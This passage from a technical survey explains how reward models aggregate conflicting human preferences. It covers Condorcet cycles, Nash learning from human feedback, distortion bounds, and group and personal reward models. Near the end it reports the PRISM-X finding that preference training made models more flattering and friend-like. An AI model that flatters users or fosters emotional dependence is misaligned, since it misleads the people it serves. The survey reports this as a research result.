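These results may not carry over to reward models, which score responses to a given prompt. Pooling over prompts can hide cycles that exist within each prompt, or create cycles that exist in none. Failing to find cycles also doesn't prove that preferences are consistent. Toyoda's test therefore reverses the usual approach. It assumes that preferences violate a weak form of transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A beats C at least half the time. The test accepts transitivity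 only when the data provide strong enough evidence against that assumption. However, it requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which Arena doesn't have.

There is more evidence of inconsistency in language models' own judgements. Chawla and colleagues asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each question with different wordings and orders. In nearly all cases, no single ranking with random noise could explain the answers. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Mixtures of several consistent rankings often predicted the answers better. These inconsistencies matter when developers use language models as annotators, but they don't show how often people's preferences form cycles. They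 appeared even for city populations, which have a correct order, so they needn't reflect conflicting values.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, leaving ties aside, some set of scores can match every majority preference if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They also show that if at least three people rank responses at random, the chance of at least one cycle approaches 100% as the number of responses grows, even if some responses tend to rank higher than others. But cycles can be rare even when at least one exists. The 57 Arena models have at least one, although nearly 99% of their triples form no cycle. And if just three people rank three responses entirely at random, the chance of a cycle is only 1 in 18.

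### Scoring pairs instead of responses

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) introduces a general preference model that gives each response a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a score.

1. For each response A, the model outputs a vector $v_A$.
2. It combines the two vectors into a score for the pair, $s(A, B) = v_A^\top W v_B$. The matrix $W$ is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping A and B reverses the sign of the result.
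3. The logistic function turns this into a probability, $P(A \succ B) = \sigma(s(A, B))$. The reversed sign ensures that the probabilities for A and for B add up to 1.

With two numbers per response, each vector is an arrow on a flat surface, and a pair's score depends on the arrows' lengths and the angle from one to the other. If the arrows for A, B and C have the same length and point 120 degrees apart, each response can beat the next by the same amount. With the right length, the model exactly predicts the two-to-one majorities in the three-group example. It still uses the logistic formula, and the only change from Bradley–Terry is that a pair's score no longer has to be the difference between two fixed numbers.

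In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, general preference models built on Gemma-2B-it, a small language model, predicted cyclic preferences almost perfectly, far better than Bradley–Terry models did. This shows that general preference models can learn cycles when the data contain them, but not that ordinary human data contain cycles.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, found a limitation. Suppose a fourth response, D, beats all three responses in the cycle. With two numbers per response, no arrow for D can work, because D can only beat responses that lie within the same half-circle, and the cycle goes all the way round. More dimensions help, but for any fixed number of them there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member. Their hybrid model adds back an ordinary score:

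$$s(A, B) = r(A) - r(B) + v_A^\top W v_B$$

D can then have a high score, while the vectors represent the cycle. On RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, the hybrid beat both Bradley–Terry and the general preference model, with a reported gain of 1.23% using Gemma-2B-it. It did particularly well on the test's ties section, so modeling cycles may explain little of the gain.

### Training as a game

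A model of pairwise preferences doesn't by itself determine which response to produce. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, there is no best response to train towards. Munos and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF), which treats the problem as a game between two language models.

1. Train a preference model to predict how often people prefer one response to another.
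2. Let two language models answer the same prompt. Each one's payoff is the probability that people prefer its response.
3. Train towards an equilibrium, where neither model can do better by changing how it responds.

Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that people prefer a response from language model $\pi$ to one from its rival $\pi'$. Leaving drift aside, NLHF looks for the model with the best worst-case result:

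$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

In the three-group example, a model that always produces A loses two thirds of the time to one that always produces C. A model that produces each response a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival, so this is the equilibrium. The equilibrium changes little when the groups are slightly unequal. With the 34/33/33 split, it produces A 34% of the time, B 32% and C 34%, whereas RLHF without a drift penalty trains a model that always produces A.

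Voting theorists call this solution a maximal lottery. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that an equilibrium always exists, and that if one option beats every other by a majority, the equilibrium always picks it. In the earlier example where 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A, NLHF without a drift penalty would therefore always produce A. Adding C makes B win with Bradley–Terry scores but not with NLHF. The 40% still never get their favourite, because without a cycle even a large minority does not make NLHF vary its responses.

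Huang and colleagues tested a related method that trains a language model by self-play, starting with the score part of their hybrid model and gradually adding the cyclic part. At best, the trained model won 44.75% of comparisons with a fixed reference model on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after correcting for response length, and 46.8% on Arena-Hard. It did better than models trained with an earlier self-play method that used either Bradley–Terry or the general preference model. But the comparison changes both the preference model and the training schedule, and a language model does the judging, so the results don't show that the new method better serves people who disagree.

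### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares RLHF and NLHF by how much average utility they can lose. It defines a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations. A distortion of 5 means that some population gets a fifth of its best achievable average utility.

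Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses A over B with probability $\sigma\big(\beta(u(A) - u(B))\big)$, where $\beta$ measures how strongly choices depend on differences in utility. With $\beta = 10$, someone who values A 0.1 above B picks A 73% of the time, and someone who values it 0.5 above B picks it 99% of the time. Every user in this analysis therefore follows a personal Bradley–Terry model, and the losses come from combining different people's choices.

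The results below assume unlimited data and hold approximately for large $\beta$:

| | RLHF | NLHF |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on drift from the starting model | At least $\beta$, at most of order $\beta^2$ | $\beta/2$ |
| With a limit on drift | At least exponential in $\beta$, and unbounded for some ways of choosing pairs | $\beta/2$ |

No method can guarantee a distortion below about $\beta/2$ if each person makes only one comparison, because win rates understate intense preferences, as in the Pell Grant case. With more comparisons per person, the limit still applies to RLHF, NLHF and any other method that meets a mild voting criterion.

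The second row, which compares each method with the best model within the drift limit, matters more in practice because developers normally restrict drift. A plausible reason for the difference is that RLHF's scores depend on comparisons with every sampled response, including ones the trained model can hardly produce under the limit, whereas NLHF's rival is subject to the same limit as the model.

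These worst cases don't measure how much utility either method loses with real users. With $\beta = 10$, NLHF guarantees only about a fifth of the best achievable average utility, and the guarantee weakens as people's choices become more predictable. The analysis also assumes that training reaches the equilibrium.

### What a game costs

Reaching an equilibrium is harder than maximising a fixed score, because the rival changes as training goes on. Huang and colleagues introduced the cyclic part gradually to keep training stable. A preference model that reads two responses together also needs a separate calculation for every pair, so the amount of computation grows with the square of the number of responses. General preference models avoid this by calculating one vector per response.

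People may not want a randomised answer either. Someone who asks a medical question twice could get conflicting advice, and couldn't tell that the conflict came from disagreement among annotators. Random variation in writing style may be harmless.

NLHF still trains one policy for everyone. In the three-group example, each person gets their favourite response a third of the time and their least favourite just as often. A model that received each user's group as input could give everyone their favourite every time.

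## Reward models for several objectives, groups and individuals

Giving different people different answers is one way to serve a population that disagrees, but not the only one. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three kinds of pluralism that a language model could have:

- Overton pluralism: the model sets out all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable.
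- Steerable pluralism: the model can faithfully adopt a given perspective, such as that of a culture or a school of philosophy.
- Distributional pluralism: the model gives each answer as often as some chosen population would.

A shared score is compatible with Overton and steerable pluralism. If annotators like answers that cover several views, those answers will score highly. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses RLHF to train a single small model to give such answers. Steering works because the scores can depend on the perspective named in the prompt. Distributional pluralism is harder, because if the penalty for drifting from the original model is weak, training can make the model give the highest-scoring answer almost every time.

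All three require someone to set limits. As Sorensen and colleagues point out, a developer has to decide which answers count as reasonable, and a poor choice can create false balance by including fringe views. The developer also has to decide which perspectives a user may request. Matching a population means repeating its harmful opinions as often as its members hold them, and for a general chatbot it isn't clear which population to match.

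### What training does to minority views

Sorensen and colleagues argue that RLHF fits the average preference and treats variation between people as noise. In their initial experiments, standard alignment methods reduced distributional pluralism, and they cited other work with similar results. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) summarises some of that evidence as showing that RLHF makes models concentrate on a few answers to opinion surveys. According to a Stanford University lecture, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) found that current post-training often has this effect.

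This loss may matter less if one answer can cover several views. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) cites Lake and colleagues, who see current alignment as compatible with this approach, called Overton pluralism. A model might also express a narrow range of views by default but adopt another view on request.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether that ability survives post-training. They took questions about everyday decisions on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism, and trained models to favour one side of each. The models soon chose that side by default on nearly all the test questions. They also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, although they had been highly steerable at the start. This happened with supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and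 DPO, and on topics absent from the training data.

Refusal explained only a small share of the failures. In most cases the model could no longer recognise which of two answers expressed the requested view. Training it only on recognition questions restored much of this ability and left its default mostly unchanged.

These runs show that a developer can't assume minority views will stay available through prompts. Most of them used completely one-sided training data, though, so they don't measure how much steerability deployed models have lost. Dierking and colleagues also propose a direct remedy for narrow defaults, in which the developer chooses how often each view should appear and maximises reward within that constraint. In theory, this changes the balance between views but leaves the mix of responses within each view the same as under RLHF.

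### Several scores and a set of weights

A reward model can keep more information by scoring each response on several attributes, such as accuracy and brevity. A weighted sum then gives the overall score:

$$r(A) = \sum_k w_k\, r_k(A)$$

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) gave an early example in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained separate reward models for problems such as irrelevance, factual errors and missing information, and changed the language model's behaviour by changing the weight given to each reward model.

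Suppose response A scores 4 for detail and 1 for brevity, while B scores 2 and 3. Someone who gives detail a weight of 0.6 and brevity 0.4 would score A at 2.8 and B at 2.4. Someone with the opposite weights would score A at 2.2 and B at 2.6. The attribute scores can represent both people, but only if each has their own weights. If a developer fixes the weights, each response again has one score for everybody, although separate attributes still make the trade-off visible and easier to change.

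The weights can also depend on the situation. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (2024), replace numerical weights with a written context, such as a criterion or a user profile, which the reward model receives along with the prompt. They keep the Bradley–Terry formula but apply it to one context at a time. To test this, they had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which a change of context reverses the preferred response. Without the context, a reward model matched the intended preference 51.0% of the time, close to chance. With the context, the same model reached 86.7%, and a version trained to use context reached 98.5%.

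Pitis and colleagues deliberately made these preferences easy to judge once the context is known, so real disagreements will be harder to judge. They also prove that the error in a predicted score gap is at most the sum of two parts, one from misjudging responses in a given context and one from inferring the wrong context. If reward models judge responses well in a given context, the remaining difficulty is finding out what a particular person wants. In their experiments, 16 to 32 expressed preferences were enough to infer a useful profile.

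### One reward model per group

Group methods look for a few sets of preferences instead of one per person. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) fit several reward models and assign annotators to the one that best explains their choices. They then train the language model to maximise the expected score of the worst-off group:

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{g}\; \mathrm{E}_{A \sim \pi}\big[r_g(A)\big]$$

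Here $g$ is a group, $r_g$ is its reward model, and $\pi$ is the language model.

This protects minorities but can leave everyone else much worse off. In the earlier population, 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and 40% value them at 0, 1 and 0.5. If we ignore drift, the method always produces B, which gives both groups a utility of 1. Always producing A would give an average utility of 6.

It is also hard to say which group is worst off, because comparisons fix only the gaps between a group's scores. A developer could add 5 to all of the smaller group's scores without contradicting that group's choices, and the method would then produce A and B half the time each. The developer has to choose a common zero point for the groups because the comparisons don't determine one.

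In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), Halpern, Micha and colleagues avoid assigning people to groups. They argue that preferences vary with context, that people with the same recorded traits can disagree sharply, and that small groups provide too little data. Instead, they learn several weighted reward functions from the annotators' pooled votes. For each pair of responses, the total weight of the functions that score one response higher should match the share of annotators who prefer it.

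For the 60/40 population above, two reward functions with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 match the population's preferences on every pair exactly, which no shared score can do. Three equally weighted functions do the same for the three groups whose pooled preferences form a cycle.

Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfect set of functions is computationally hard in general, but that a small set can come close. The number of functions needed grows in proportion to $1/\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted average squared error. In practice, they train the functions one at a time, each to correct the errors left by the previous ones. On four datasets, two to four functions were enough to beat the best possible result for a single function.

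The experiment doesn't show that the ensemble predicts pooled preferences better than Bradley–Terry probabilities do. When annotators split 60/40, a single function has to pick one side, which gives a squared error of at least 0.16. A Bradley–Terry model that predicts 60% has no error on the same pair. The ensemble's advantage comes in the next step, because training one language model per function preserves a split that training one model hard on a single score would erase.

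Pooled votes also don't show which functions are right. Suppose half of a population ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Votes on every pair split 50/50, as they would if half ranked them B, A, C and half ranked them C, A, B. An ensemble based on the first two rankings would produce A half the time, while one based on the second two would never produce it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that recovering the true mixture is impossible without annotator identities, and that matching the pairwise votes doesn't guarantee matching people's first choices.

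### One reward model per person

Personal reward models usually reuse the weighted sum, but give person $i$ their own weights:

$$r_i(A) = \sum_k w_{i,k}\, f_k(A)$$

The functions $f_k$ are the same for everyone, and the model learns them from the comparisons rather than using named attributes such as brevity. These models give each person their own score $r_i$ instead of a shared one, but they keep the Bradley–Terry formula, so the probability that person $i$ prefers A to B is still $\sigma(r_i(A) - r_i(B))$.

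Few people will make enough comparisons to fit all this from scratch. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, therefore train a model to adapt quickly:

1. Start each person with the same weights.
2. Adjust the weights using a few of that person's comparisons.
3. Test the adjusted weights on the person's other comparisons, then change the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adjustment works better. People whom the model serves badly count for more in this step.

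Cai and colleagues tested the method on PRISM, the dataset of ratings by 1,500 people, where users had an average of only six conversations each. It predicted 65.3% of choices correctly, compared with 64.4% for a Bradley–Terry model with one shared score. Part of that gain came from a newer underlying model; with the older one that most of the rival methods used, the method's accuracy was 64.9%. On a dataset of summaries with 100 training comparisons per person, the equivalent gain was one percentage point. Most of the other personalized methods they tested on PRISM did no better than the shared score.

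Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, suggest that lack of data isn't the whole explanation. They split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. Removing the deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on Community Alignment, Meta's dataset from five countries, even though the people in the sample had made a median of 225 comparisons each. There was no gain on PRISM either.

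The method can find personal preferences when the data contain them. On artificial data built around opposed tastes, personal scores predicted 91% of choices and a shared score predicted 52%. Eldagla and colleagues also planted opposed preferences in the PRISM data and recovered them. But all their models represent responses with a fixed numerical summary from an existing reward model. If that summary leaves out the features that people disagree about, no set of personal weights can capture those disagreements. The planted preferences were designed to be expressible in the summary, so recovering them doesn't rule out such an omission.

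The same work gives a reason to be cautious about high published accuracies. The released code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method, formatted rejected responses as lists with brackets and quotation marks, but preferred responses as ordinary text. A model could therefore identify the preferred response from its punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues fixed this, LoRe's accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

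People can agree about responses and still rate them differently, since one person may rarely go above 70 while another often gives 100. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, adjusted a shared score for each person's rating habits. This reduced the error in predicted PRISM ratings by 8.6% but left the accuracy of predicted choices at 68.3%, because rescaling doesn't change which response scores highest. Raj also found that age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained very little of the variation in these habits, so demographic groups would be a poor substitute for personal data here.

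### Tests with benchmarks and real users

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on 2,830 questions, each with a record of what the asker wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that met those wishes and one that did not. The best reward model chose the right response 75.9% of the time in its strongest subject area. A model that was shown the asker's wishes scored between 97.8% and 99.1%.

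The reward models in the main test had no information about the person, so the gap mainly shows how much that information would help. However, adding a person's past questions directly to the prompt made standard reward models less accurate. Training a separate model to turn those questions into a list of the person's likely wishes worked better.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about conflicting preferences, because each question has one person and so no two people disagree about the same responses. Human raters gave the rejected responses about half a point less for helpfulness on a five-point scale, although Ma and colleagues describe the two responses as similar in general quality. A shared score can therefore get some pairs right by ranking the better response higher.

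A stronger test is to ask people whether they prefer a model trained on their own choices. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 PRISM participants back after two years to talk to four models from the Llama family without knowing which was which. One was trained on PRISM's pooled preferences. Another was trained on the same data with a personalized version of DPO, which keeps the logistic formula but adds a set of learned numbers for each participant. The third was a generic model, and the fourth received a description of the participant in its prompt.

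| Model | Chosen as best first response | Average rating out of 100, compared with the generic model |
|---|---|---|
| Personal training | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled training | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic | 22.0% | |
| Personal prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Personal training beat pooled training by about 1.5 points out of 100. The difference in first choices was borderline statistically significant, and the difference in rankings after a full conversation wasn't significant. Most of the benefit came from training on a diverse group's feedback rather than from fitting each individual. This may be because people return to the same topics. A pooled model can learn what people who ask about a given topic tend to like, so it is already partly adapted to them.

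Personal prompts may still work. Kirk and colleagues used small open models and hadn't optimised the prompts, and the prompted models wrote shorter responses, which participants liked less. After adjusting for length, the prompted models' disadvantage in choices and rankings was no longer significant. The personally trained model kept an advantage over the generic one.

Training on preferences also made the models more flattering, by half a point on a ten-point scale, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both traits. This finding combines pooled and personal training, so personalisation isn't the sole cause. Kirk and colleagues warn that models trained this way may expose people to a narrower range of views and make them more emotionally dependent, though the experiment didn't measure long-term effects. Halpern and colleagues keep their ensembles small because they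 have a similar worry about echo chambers.

*PRISM-X* offers evidence on whether people have stable preferences to learn. When participants reread the description of ideal AI behaviour they had written two years earlier, 92% agreed that it still reflected their views. Their judgements of particular conversations were less consistent. The model a participant ranked first was also the one they rated highest in only 69% of cases. When GPT-4o read the real conversations and played the part of each participant, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Results for personal reward models that rely on simulated users are therefore weak evidence about real users.

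### What developers have disclosed

Early systems such as InstructGPT pooled their annotators' judgments. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) had separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. It used the safety score when a prompt looked risky or a response scored low on safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise. This choice did not depend on the person. Halpern and colleagues reported in 2025 that several prominent developers still trained only on a single winner per pair of responses.

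Developers have also begun to publish documents describing how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. In 2025 OpenAI compared the Model Spec with the views of about 1,000 people from around the world and revised parts of it. Written rules can make feedback more consistent, because annotators who disagree about a question can still agree on whether a response followed the rules.

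A rule settles a disagreement without representing the different views. In the Pell Grant example, a developer could require the chatbot to mention financial aid whenever a student asks about costs, which would help the 20% who need the information. But the rule doesn't reflect the preference of the 80% who would rather not read about the grant, and the developer still decides whose view prevails, even after consulting the public. A rule that requires the model to present several views on contested questions comes closer to representation, since its goal is Overton pluralism.

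Deployed assistants mostly rely on the prompt to adapt to individuals. According to Kirk and colleagues, the usual method is to add a user's instructions, or a summary of past conversations, to the prompt. A single model can then serve people with different wishes, if training hasn't damaged its ability to follow them. Participants in *PRISM-X* found it more acceptable to be asked for their preferences (74 out of 100) than to have them inferred (53).

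Much less is public about the reward models behind current assistants. Outsiders generally can't tell how many people judge each pair, whether training uses individual votes or the majority's choice, how developers weight different objectives, or whether any reward model receives information about the user.
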